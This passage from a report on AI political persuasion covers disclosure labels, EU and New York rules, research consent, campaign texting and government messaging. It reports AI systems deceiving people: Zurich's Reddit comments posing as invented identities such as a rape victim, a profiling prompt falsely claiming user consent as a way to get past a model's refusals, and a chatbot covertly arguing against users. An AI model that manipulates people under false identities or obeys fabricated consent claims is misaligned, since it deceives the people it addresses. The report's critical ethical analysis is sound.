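These findings may not extend to a letter from 2050. Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert, and its messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers may find credible whoever the author is. The researchers expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound personal and human, as Pat's letter does.

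Earlier studies of labels also had mixed results. The 2024 survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes one experiment in which readers found arguments with an AI label less persuasive than the same arguments under a human name, and others in which the label made little difference.

### General warnings about AI

A warning can work without naming the sender or the message. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text before they talked to a chatbot. These participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

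Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). The reductions were modest in absolute terms, at 1.8 points out of 100 in a conversation about housing policy and a little over 3 points in conversations on 15 other political topics. The housing chatbot used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others, and Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the warning's effect across strategies or topics.

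Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. With only about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the general warning accounts for most of the effect, schools, platforms or election authorities could provide it without relying on the campaign to be honest.

### Resistance and better judgement

A warning that makes people harder to persuade doesn't necessarily improve their judgement, because it can also turn them against accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to correct the belief.

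Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party. The strongest version, which added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, cut persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). After reading it, 22% of people abandoned the mistaken belief altogether, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning. People who read the strongest warning also wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more.

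This warning left people less well informed by the standards of mainstream economics. Political opponents could use the same kind of warning against any accurate message that AI helped write. For instance, a story about satellites and card payments might lose its effect on someone who would have learned something true from it.

A good disclosure would therefore weaken misleading messages more than accurate ones. None of these experiments tested whether its disclosure did this. Orchinik and Rand found, encouragingly, that their warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, but this doesn't show that it helped people tell good claims from bad ones.

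### When readers find out afterwards

Telling people that AI wrote what they are reading also matters for reasons other than persuasion. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, parents read stories about changes to school zones and learned only afterwards that AI had written them. Many didn't mind, because the stories still seemed typical or realistic. Several were upset, especially those who had read stories rich in personal experience, and some felt scammed.

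The researchers also interviewed 21 people in the district where the stories were in use, explaining to them that AI had condensed thousands of comments from residents and that people had reviewed the results. Most interviewees accepted this, and only five had criticisms, which were restrained. The interviewees differed from the parents in the experiment in what they knew, but they also had a stake in the decision and were talking to a researcher, while the parents typed anonymous comments.

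Still, the contrast suggests that a sender should explain early what the AI did and what people did. The explanation matters even more for a letter from 2050, because nobody has lived through that year, whereas the school stories drew on real residents' experiences.

### Disclosing the assumptions

No experiment described here told readers the assumptions behind a scenario. If a campaign puts those assumptions behind a link, most readers will probably miss them. The school project's stories included citations to the original comments, which many interviewees valued, but users opened them in only 194 of 1,675 sessions, or about 12%.

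A test of disclosure could use the story about a 12-month delay in medical care, which came from a model with an average delay of three months. Half the readers would see a sentence above the story saying that it shows the worst tenth of cases. Researchers would then ask all the readers how long the average delay would be. The disclosure would succeed if it brought the answers closer to three months, whether or not support for the policy fell.

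### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets labelling rules for AI. Makers of chatbots must ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. Organisations that use AI must disclose its use in deepfakes and certain published texts. Makers of AI generators must add marks to their output that software can detect but readers can't see.

A late amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties alone, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin. It also gave generators already on the market in August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

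The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed reading of these duties, although they don't bind the courts. Suppose a party in an EU country uses a language model to write a letter from 2050 in favour of a carbon tax. What it must disclose depends on the form:

- **The same letter for everyone.** If the party puts the letter on its website, the text is published, and it communicates opinions on a matter of public interest. The party must say that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility.
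- **A different letter for each parent.** The duty covers text that a fairly large number of unrelated people can read, and excludes private correspondence. A letter that only one parent receives may fall outside it, even if the party sends 100,000 of them.
- **A video of 2050.** A realistic video counts as a deepfake if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful to some of its likely viewers. The date may prevent that. If it doesn't, the party must label the video.
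- **A chatbot that speaks as the child.** It must tell users that it is AI. The guidelines add that AI agents should reveal on whose behalf they act.

The fictional form of the letter doesn't exempt it. Article 50 lets evidently fictional or satirical works carry a label that doesn't spoil them, but only if they are images, audio or video. The guidelines exclude AI-generated fantasy novels from the text rule because the novels don't aim to inform the public, but a party campaigning for a tax would struggle to argue the same about its letter.

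The exception for reviewed text may do more good than the label itself. Review has to include fact-checking, not just a spelling check or a quick glance. A competent reviewer would probably catch the claim in Pat's letter that temperatures had exceeded the worst projections. But the party would be checking its own letter, and readers would see neither an AI label nor the results of the check.

The rules also have gaps. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional reasons doesn't have to label it, and neither does someone who only reposts another person's video. The guidelines class text auto-completion as a tool that doesn't interact directly with people, so the chatbot rule probably wouldn't cover the suggestions in the As-If Machine. A labelled message is still unlawful if it breaks another rule, such as the Act's ban on certain manipulative practices in Article 5.

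### Political advertising in the EU

Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, comes closer to requiring disclosure of intent. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it, a political advertisement must be labelled as such and name its sponsor. If the sponsor uses personal data to choose who sees it, recipients must also be told the main criteria and logic used to select them.

This could fill the gap that Article 50 leaves for personal messages such as the party's letter. A parent who receives a letter with their child's name in it would learn that the party had paid for it and had selected parents of young children. Someone a campaign had targeted for being anxious would also be entitled to an explanation of that choice. This addresses the worry about hidden influence much more directly than an AI label does, but the explanation doesn't cover why the letter tries to make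 the parent feel guilty.

### New York's rule and the courts

With no federal rule, some American states require labels on AI in political advertisements. New York requires anyone who knowingly distributes "materially deceptive media" in a political communication to state, "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated", according to 404 Media's *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*.

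The nominee, Bruce Blakeman, had posted an AI-generated video of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, in the style of a drug advertisement. The state's Democratic Party asked the Board of Elections to investigate. Blakeman replied that people like satire, which the law exempts. Hochul has proposed going further by banning AI-generated depictions of candidates in political advertisements within 90 days of an election.

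Free-speech law limits how far states can regulate deceptive election content. In October 2024, a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* blocked most of a California law on such content. The case began with a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement.

New York's rule would probably not require a label on a letter written as if from 2050. The prescribed wording refers only to images, video and audio, and nobody could mistake the letter for a genuine one. A realistic video of a ruined New York might need the label, but viewers couldn't learn from the label whether the policy could lead to such a future.

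### The rules compared with the evidence

The table applies the three sets of rules to a party's written letter that everyone can read, and adds what the experiments found.

| Disclosure | Article 50 | Regulation 2024/900 | New York's AI rule | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authorship | Required, unless someone has reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it | Not required | Probably not required | None detected |
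| Sponsor | Not required | Required | Not required | Not tested separately |
| Persuasive aim and method | Not required | Partly, through the advertising label and any targeting notice | Not required | Cut by about half |
| Assumptions | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not tested |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding a disclosure of intent to the AI label, with Regulation 2024/900 as a possible model. They want the disclosure to be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could misdescribe its own aims. They acknowledge that it could also damage trust in governments that use AI to inform people honestly.

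The prompt would be the most useful document to audit for a future-scenario message, because it would show whether the sender had asked for the worst case, supplied the figures or ruled out a hopeful ending. A party could publish the full prompt for journalists and opponents to check, and put the two or three most important facts at the top of the letter.

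## What consent does research on AI persuasion require?

Researchers who test persuasive AI messages should normally get participants' consent first. If a study carries little risk and couldn't work otherwise, they may withhold its exact purpose, but they should explain it afterwards. In 2024 and 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments on Reddit under invented identities without the consent of the users, who thought they were arguing with people.

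### The main rules

Informed consent means that people agree to take part after learning what a study involves, what risks it carries and that they can stop. The main rules in the United States are the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations covering research on people that is funded or conducted by most government departments. Many universities apply similar standards to all their research. An ethics committee, known in the US as an institutional review board, decides whether a study complies.

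Some low-risk research is exempt from most of these rules. The exemptions cover many surveys and "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks unlikely to offend adults or affect them for long. Participants must agree to such a task in advance. Researchers can mislead participants about its purpose and keep the exemption only if they warn them that they will be misled and the participants agree.

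An exempt study usually needs no further oversight once the university confirms that it qualifies. A non-exempt study needs the review board's approval, but under a separate rule, since 2019 most low-risk ones haven't needed a new review every year. A study can be exempted because it looks low-risk without anyone examining the wording of a letter to a parent.

A board can also waive consent for a non-exempt study. The main conditions are that the study poses minimal risk, that it would be impracticable without the waiver, and that the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Risk is minimal if it's no greater than what people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. Where appropriate, researchers must afterwards give participants the information they left out.

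The American Psychological Association's ethics code is more specific about deception. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that is likely to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. Researchers usually give this explanation in a debriefing, which should also correct any misunderstandings.

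In principles adopted in 2020, the American Political Science Association calls for consent especially when people would plausibly refuse if asked. It also says that researchers generally shouldn't compromise political processes without the consent of the people they directly engage, and that researchers can't delegate their ethical judgement to a review board.

### How consent can change the result

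Suppose a consent form says, "We are testing whether a letter in your child's voice makes you support a carbon tax." Parents who read that may respond differently to the letter. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed a chatbot's aim and methods before a conversation, its effect fell by about half. If a frank consent form also halved the effects of two messages that would otherwise raise support by 10 and 6 points, the study would measure increases of 5 and 3 points. It would still identify the stronger message, but it would underestimate both messages' effects on people who don't know the aim.

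Telling people a study's aim can also affect who takes part. Powdthavee and colleagues gave the letters study its neutral title, "Perspectives on Future Scenarios", partly so that people interested in the climate wouldn't be more likely to join. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, however, only ten of about 500 people left around the time they saw the card that revealed the chatbot's aim, compared with five of about 500 at the card that revealed only that it was AI. These participants had already started a paid survey, so the same words in an advertisement might put off more people.

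Disclosure doesn't always weaken persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told people that an AI model would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, and detected no loss of persuasive effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result may differ partly because their card revealed secrecy.

One compromise is authorised deception, in which researchers state in the consent form that they will withhold or misstate some details and explain them at the end. This respects people's choice better than a misleading description does, but it may make them warier. Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning about language models cut persuasion by about half, even though it did not name the side the chatbot argued for. A notice that a study leaves out some details is vaguer and might have less effect. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the consent form.

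Another option is to measure people's responses before and after telling them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot that could receive data on their heart rate and pupil size. They had two conversations before learning this and two after. Everyone had to follow the same order because people can't forget on request what they've been told, so differences between the earlier and later conversations could also come from practice or tiredness.

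Some research questions seem to require lying to participants. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed everyday opinions, such as the best time of day to exercise. The researchers told some of them that their partner was human, although AI wrote all the replies. If the researchers had used real human partners, the replies would have differed too, and the studies couldn't have isolated the effect of people's beliefs about their partner. This is a good case for deception under the psychologists' code, especially when the topics are so harmless.

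The case is weaker for letters from 2050, because their position is obvious. Most readers would soon work out that the letters might influence their views on policy, so disclosing this on a consent form would give away little. The form could also describe what people will experience without revealing what the researchers expect to find, for example with the sentence "You may read an emotional letter written as if by your child."

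### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their minds, which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich team used AI to write replies there without telling anyone on the forum.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe the procedure. The system generated 16 possible replies to a post, and a language model compared them in a tournament. The team posted the winner after a random delay. There were three kinds of reply:

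- Generic replies used no personal profile of the author.
- Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had inferred from the author's earlier posts.
- Community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

The team's instructions to the profiling model later became public. They said that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, but the users had done neither. A prompt in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a laboratory study of persuasion, similarly told the model that the user had signed a waiver accepting possible deception. A model can't check such statements, so they aren't evidence of consent, and a false one could get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse.

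According to the university, a faculty ethics committee assessed the project in April 2024 and told the researchers that the forum study would be exceptionally challenging. Its advice, which wasn't legally binding, was to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum's moderators say that the committee had assessed a plan to use arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. If so, the committee didn't know when it gave its advice that the study would profile individual users.

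The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment was over. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April. They objected that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments and that its users had not come there to be experimented on. They also listed some of the invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. They asked the university to block publication, apologise and strengthen its oversight.

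The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that the forum's users ask for arguments against their views. They also said it was important to measure the danger because malicious actors could already use the same technology for far worse purposes.

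Part of this defence is sound, because the forum offered a realistic test that a survey can't easily reproduce. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, but that method doesn't show whether the person who wrote the original post would have changed their mind. The researchers could, however, have asked for volunteers willing to receive some undisclosed AI replies over several months. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than other users, but they would have had a choice about taking part. The team's other arguments are weaker. Users who ask strangers for counterarguments haven't agreed to hear from an invented rape victim, and the team's check for harm was too narrow, since it let such identities through.

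The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, including coordinating with online communities before such experiments. It initially declined to block publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Within days of the moderators' announcement, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish their results.

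American rules didn't govern this Swiss study, but under them the exemption for benign interventions would not have applied, because nobody had agreed to take part. A review board might still have waived consent if it considered an online argument a minimal risk. The political scientists' principles weigh against a waiver, because the forum's ban on undisclosed AI was good evidence that many users would have refused.

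### What the AI comments contained

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed then analysed. The archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The analysis classified them by how they used identity, authority and common biases in reasoning:

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Spoke from an invented identity | 42.9% |
| Referred to an identity of the reader or another group | 46.1% |
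| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Appealed to outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Claimed formal credentials | 3.9% |
| Disagreed with or corrected the reader | 93.3% |
| Conceded or agreed with something | 72.6% |

The share of comments with an invented identity is the most serious finding for consent. If the classification is right, 657 comments included a first-person claim that no language model could truthfully make, so the false identities in the moderators' complaint were part of a wider pattern rather than a few cases the team had failed to catch.

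The AI comments were more adversarial than human counterarguments on the forum, appealed to authority more, and relied more on outside sources relative to personal experience. People on the forum tell personal stories too, but readers can reasonably expect those stories to have happened to someone.

The 46.1% figure doesn't show how many comments the team personalised, because one comment counted as referring to identity for mentioning teenagers and another for mentioning American tourists. The archive doesn't record which model or kind of reply produced each comment. Because Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the AI's text, their own work was exempt from ethics review, but it can't show how users responded or whether the false identities made the comments more persuasive.

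### Consent in four other studies

| Study | Ethics review | What people knew beforehand | What the researchers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powdthavee and colleagues | Exempt (MIT) | The neutral title | The focus on climate, until the survey reached it |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Exempt from ongoing oversight (University of Michigan) | The general scenario | The plot that guided the AI's suggestions |
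| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Approved (University of Bamberg) | In one group, the chatbot's aim and instructions | In the other two groups, the instruction to persuade |
| Kalla | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | The chatbot's persuasive purpose |

In the letters study, all the parents gave informed consent at the start and received a debriefing at the end. The neutral title was a mild form of concealment, and avoiding a self-selected sample was a good reason for it. But only parents in the child-letter group had to enter their child's details, and they did so after consenting. Prolific doesn't usually pay people who leave a study early, so a parent who objected at that point would probably have lost the $2 fee. A consent form could have mentioned the child's details without revealing the hypothesis.

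Ashkinaze and colleagues were more open about the content. In the advertisement and consent form for the study on delayed medical care, they warned people about serious medical content. These warnings may deter seriously ill people, which makes the sample less representative. That tradeoff seems reasonable, because without a warning, someone waiting for cancer treatment could unexpectedly read a story about a 14-month delay.

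Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a chatbot that hid its aim, but they presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so participants had some idea of its purpose. No real campaign was involved. In the debriefing, they explained the different groups and repeated that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade. This was a proportionate use of deception for one short conversation about policy.

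In the abstract for the eight-week experiment, Kalla writes that the chatbot argued "stealthily" against participants' views, but doesn't state what they had agreed to or whether they were debriefed. They used a custom-built chatbot assigned for the study, so unlike the Reddit users, they presumably knew they were taking part in research. But people who agree to try a chatbot haven't necessarily agreed to let it covertly argue against their views for weeks, especially when they may also use it for private matters.

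An eight-week study is also hard to call a brief intervention, so under the Common Rule it would probably need a review board's approval rather than an exemption. Authorised deception would suit it well, because people could agree beforehand that the chatbot might sometimes try to influence them in ways the researchers would explain later. The tiny effect on attitudes doesn't settle whether the consent was adequate, because nobody could have known the result when people signed up.

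### Distress

A letter written as if from a reader's own child can cause distress that a leaflet on the same policy would not. Powdthavee and colleagues required participants to have a child aged 15 or under, but they report no check for parents whose child was seriously ill. Such a parent could have received a cheerful letter about the child's wedding at 34.

The letters made no detectable difference to average fear or guilt, but an average can hide severe reactions. If 1% of the 480 parents in the child-letter group, or about five people, had moved from the bottom of the five-point guilt scale to the top, the group's average would have risen by only 0.04 points. Powdthavee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure discomfort directly. A study like this should warn people about the content, let them skip the letter without losing their payment, and ask afterwards whether it upset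 them.

Personalisation makes distress harder to predict, because the model can invent a detail that touches on a loss the researchers don't know about. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, for example, one message included a suggestion about a phone call to an aunt who had died.

### A child's data

The child whose name, age, gender and location went into a letter was too young to give legal consent and probably never knew the information was used. Under the Common Rule, people can count as research subjects if researchers obtain identifiable private information about them, even if they never answer a question. A review board should therefore consider the child as well as the parent.

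Powdthavee and colleagues made their raw data public. Sharing data helps other researchers check the results, but a first name, an age and a small town could identify a child. Researchers must remove details like these before posting the file.

Researchers could avoid most of this risk. The sample letters barely use the child's details, so a model could write the letter with blanks for the name and city. The parent's browser could then fill in the blanks without sending the details to the researchers or the AI company. Parents could also use a nickname instead of the child's real name.

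### False beliefs that outlast the study

In a debriefing, researchers can correct claims about the present and about what a policy would do, although they can't tell people what 2050 will be like. In the letters study, they could explain that temperatures in the bad future don't really exceed the worst projections. In the medical study, they could explain that the tripling of waiting times was their own assumption.

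Costello and colleagues used an AI model to increase people's belief in conspiracy theories, then reversed the increase with a correction. But people whom the model had argued into a theory rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whom it had argued out of one. A debriefing should therefore explain both which claims were false and how the model misled people.

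Researchers can check whether a debriefing works by doing it in stages. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, participants first learned about an AI adviser's hidden incentive, then rated its advice again and judged whether its behaviour was moral, and finally received the full debriefing. A study of future scenarios could also ask participants whether they would have taken part had they known everything. If many said no, later researchers would struggle to justify assuming consent.

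The Zurich team couldn't reach everyone it had affected, because it couldn't identify people who read an AI comment without replying. Some of them may still believe the invented story they read.

### Effects on real elections

Persuasion research can affect people who never took part if participants later vote. Lin and colleagues ran their chatbot experiments before real elections, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that candidate ratings in Canada and Poland shifted by ten points on average.

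Assigning people at random to chatbots for opposing candidates limits the overall effect on an election but doesn't remove it. Suppose 1,000 voters talk with a chatbot for one candidate and 1,000 with a chatbot for the other. If the first chatbot persuades 30 people to switch from one candidate to the other and the second persuades 20 to switch the opposite way, the margin changes by 20 votes, which could decide a local election.

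Researchers should correct any false claims before participants vote, even if a later debriefing would give a better measure of whether the effect lasts. They could avoid this conflict by testing an invented policy or by running the study after the election.

### The argument that campaigns already do this

One could argue that researchers shouldn't be held to a higher standard than campaigns, which send persuasive messages without anyone's consent. On this view, if people already receive persuasive AI texts like those CBS News describes, an experiment exposes them to nothing new.

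This has some force as an argument about risk. People routinely receive political texts from named senders, so a similar message in an experiment may well pose minimal risk. But minimal risk is only one of the conditions for waiving consent, and it has to be judged against what people already encounter. Voters are used to campaign texts, but not to letters written in their child's voice or strangers who make up an account of rape to win an argument.

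People also don't necessarily accept what campaigns do. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied how people in the US and UK judge such outreach and found penalties both for trying to persuade people and for using AI. Even when people put up with a practice from campaigns, they have not agreed to let scientists use it on them.

The Zurich team's argument, that malicious actors could do the same, would also justify researchers copying any harmful practice that someone else might use. The danger is a good reason to fund the research and to look harder for volunteers, but researchers still need people's consent.

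The argument is strongest when the message would go out anyway. If a campaign has already decided to send a letter from 2050 to half the households in a district, researchers could persuade it to choose those households at random. They could then survey people in both halves, with their consent, and learn how the letter works in practice without increasing the number of people who receive it. Accordingly, under the political scientists' guidance, the principle on political impact doesn't usually apply to studies of interventions by third parties. Researchers who write the letter themselves, or suggest a more deceptive version, can't rely on that exception.

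## Who may use language models to shape public opinion, and within what limits?

Campaigners should be free to use language models to argue for a policy, as long as they do so openly and their opponents can see and answer what they send. Governments should face tighter limits, because they control public money and records that their critics lack. Current law does not restrict most honest political persuasion that uses AI. AI companies' own rules are stricter in some respects, but they vary, and OpenAI forbids messages that its competitors allow.

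### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 US midterms, a growing number of campaigns used language models to text with voters. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a person almost always writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. According to CBS News, the chatbots work from campaign-approved material, record what voters care about, and can hold thousands of conversations a day.

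Vector Political, one of the firms that sell this service, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. One of its partners told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond, well above the 1.7% that another campaign reported. Firms and campaigns have reasons to choose flattering figures, and the firms say their clients prefer not to discuss the practice publicly.

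Some companies that rely on human texters object to using generative AI to text voters. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, thinks it is unethical for generative AI to communicate with voters, and that a disclaimer helps but defeats the purpose of texting them. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive campaigns, worries that a chatbot will give false information or that someone will trick it into saying something horrific while speaking for the candidate. These objections could be right even though both firms would lose business to AI.

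Campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant. Even if every campaign made this disclosure and every chatbot told the truth, some objections would remain, because they concern the effect on democracy rather than on any one voter.

### Money and access to models

Political equality requires that citizens have roughly equal chances to influence shared decisions. Persuasive AI could make those chances less equal by giving more influence to whoever can pay for more messages. One could reply that political advertising is already unequal, and that a cheaper method should help the campaigns with the least money.

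Making persuasion cheaper doesn't by itself narrow the gap between richer and poorer campaigns. Suppose one campaign has $10,000 and another has $1 million. If it costs $100 to persuade a voter, the first persuades 100 people and the second 10,000, a difference of 9,900. If chatbots cut the cost to $60, which is within the range Chen and colleagues estimated, the campaigns persuade about 167 and 16,667 people, a difference of 16,500. The richer campaign still persuades 100 times as many people, and its lead has grown by two-thirds.

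Language models may help poorer campaigns more than richer ones. A richer campaign will eventually run out of people it can persuade, and a poorer one may previously have been unable to afford a professional campaign. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants, so a candidate for a town council can now get writing of that standard for almost nothing.

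Ace Parsi, a Democrat in an uphill race for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lack local support. His campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters because it wanted them to feel that someone was listening to them.

Parties' use of AI can differ because of willingness as well as money. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans as much keener than Democrats on the new tools, including one that forecasts public opinion with simulated people. A Republican strategist suggested to Javaid that AI's environmental footprint and its effects on labour make it harder for Democrats to embrace. A party that declines to use a tool hasn't suffered the same unfairness as one that can't afford it. The gap may also close. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced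 in America* (2025) cites a survey in which most members of the American Association of Political Consultants said their firms already used AI regularly.

The equality argument is strong, but it applies to all paid persuasion. It supports spending limits and public funding for campaigns better than it supports a ban on AI. A ban would let wealthy campaigns keep their consultants and leave poorer ones with neither consultants nor AI.

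### Control by a few companies

Another worry is the concentration of power in a few companies, which decide what the leading models will argue and for whom, while voters have no say. Anthropic's rules for its model Claude show how quickly such decisions can change. Until September 2025, they broadly prohibited campaign and lobbying content. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then allowed political writing but still prohibited voter targeting. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting in November 2026. Each version may be defensible, but a private company has twice changed what campaigns can do with Claude within 14 months.

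A company could also influence its users directly, without any campaign. Badouard (2026) notes in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* that, according to laboratory studies, chatbots influence people mainly through how they select and present information. Media sociologists have argued since the 1950s that such influence is limited and mostly indirect, passing through the people we talk to. Kalla's eight-week experiment also suggests that the influence is small, since covert persuasion had almost no effect. However, a slant in a popular chatbot would push all its users the same way, whereas rival campaigns partly cancel each other out.

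People rarely ask a chatbot outright how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found such requests in about 0.01% of the American conversations. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. That is an ordinary use of a reference source, but a slanted selection of facts would be hardest to notice in answers to such questions.

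Companies respond by training models to be even-handed. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two Claude models scored 95% and 96% on a test of whether they engage equally thoroughly with views from across the political spectrum. Anthropic designed the test but published the method and data so that others can repeat it. Such a test can detect a model that writes a long defence of one side and a single sentence for the other, but it can't determine which groups should be able to use the model for their campaigns. Competition between companies protects groups' access better, because a group that one company turns away can go to another.

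### Private messages and public debate

Democratic debate also depends on people being able to discuss the same claims. When a party puts a letter written as if from 2050 on a billboard, journalists can check it and opponents can answer it. This is harder when the party sends out 100,000 different letters, because each reader sees only one and nobody outside the campaign sees them all.

Suppose a carbon tax would raise $10 billion a year. A campaign sends letters telling parents that the money could pay for a childcare programme, commuters that it could pay for new railways, and pensioners that it could pay for heating grants. Each programme would cost the full $10 billion, so every claim is true on its own, but the tax could pay for only one of the three. The campaign has built support for $30 billion of spending, and a voter who reads only one letter cannot tell that other groups were offered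 different uses for the same money.

Canvassers have always adapted their message to the person at the door, but a model can do this for a whole electorate, without volunteers who could compare what they told different voters. A conversation with a model can also inform people better than an advertisement does. Tom Carroll, who co-founded the texting firm Convos, told Deseret News (2026) that its service is "just as much a tool for the voter", since people can text the number back at any time during the campaign. A voter who wants to know about a candidate's school policy may get an answer within 30 seconds, in any language. But the chatbot has only the information the campaign has given it, so it will explain the candidate's plan better than the case against it.

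Publishing the messages would solve much of this problem without banning them. A campaign could release every template and prompt, and list the groups that received each version, so that a journalist could see all its promises together. It could also send everyone the same text, which might be only slightly less persuasive, because tailoring added little to persuasion in the largest experiments.

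### The claim that future people need a voice

Some advocates might accept these worries but argue that their cause justifies an exception. People born after a climate vote will live with its results, but they can't vote in it, donate or answer an advertisement. Present voters may also care too little about distant risks. On this view, a letter from 2050 corrects an imbalance by representing people whom the political system ignores.

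Future people have no vote, and majority support today doesn't make a policy that harms them acceptable. Whether today's voters neglect future people depends on the issue. Parents in the letters experiment generally favoured the climate package even without reading a letter, so they can't have been indifferent to 2050. Neglect is more plausible for satellite security, which many people have never thought about.

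The argument is weakest where it moves from future people's interests to a particular message. Nobody can ask future people what they want. They will probably want a stable climate, but also affordable energy, good hospitals and a government without crushing debts, and these aims can conflict. A letter written as if from 2050 therefore reflects its sender's judgment about how to weigh them.

Even if the sender weighs future people's interests correctly, the defence justifies drawing attention to future risks, but not exaggerating them. If voters underestimate a risk, the remedy is to describe it accurately. Exaggeration could just as easily make them overestimate it, and would harm future people too if it led to a policy that didn't work.

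Future people can also have representatives who work in public. A 2015 law in Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions and can review what they do. Ministers, voters and journalists can dispute the commissioner's advice, which they couldn't do with a letter that only one parent had read.

### A ministry's letters from 2050

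Suppose a climate ministry takes children's names and ages from school records and has a language model write to every parent in their child's voice, supporting a carbon tax that parliament is debating. The ministry believes the tax will protect those children, and its figures are sound.

A good cause doesn't justify a ministry using school records to win support for a carbon tax. Parents gave the information so that their children could go to school, not so that the state could write them more persuasive messages. Taxpayers who oppose the tax would be paying for the campaign. Most importantly, voters are supposed to judge the government, and a ministry that uses personal records to shape their judgement weakens the main check on its own power. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect governments to be attracted to persuasive chatbots as a way to build support, but warn that people may turn against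 the sponsor when they learn that the chatbot was meant to persuade them.

Another useful test is whether an opposing group could use the same defence. A group that thinks the tax will close factories could write as a child who had to leave home at 18 to find work, and a group worried about public debt could write as one who pays half their salary in tax. The makers of "Netherlands in 2050" could also say they were protecting future citizens. All of them may sincerely believe they speak for those citizens.

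If the defence covers every sender, parents will receive several letters in the voice of the same child, each supporting a different policy. Limiting it to senders who are right would require someone to decide who is right before the public has, and a ministry can't fairly decide that about its own policy.

The ministry could still legitimately depict 2050 by publishing one scenario for everyone, with its sources, assumptions and probability, and funding an independent body to publish the strongest opposing scenario alongside it. A campaign group has more freedom to be one-sided, because it spends its supporters' money and its rivals can reply, but it shouldn't take a child's name from a data broker either.

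### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

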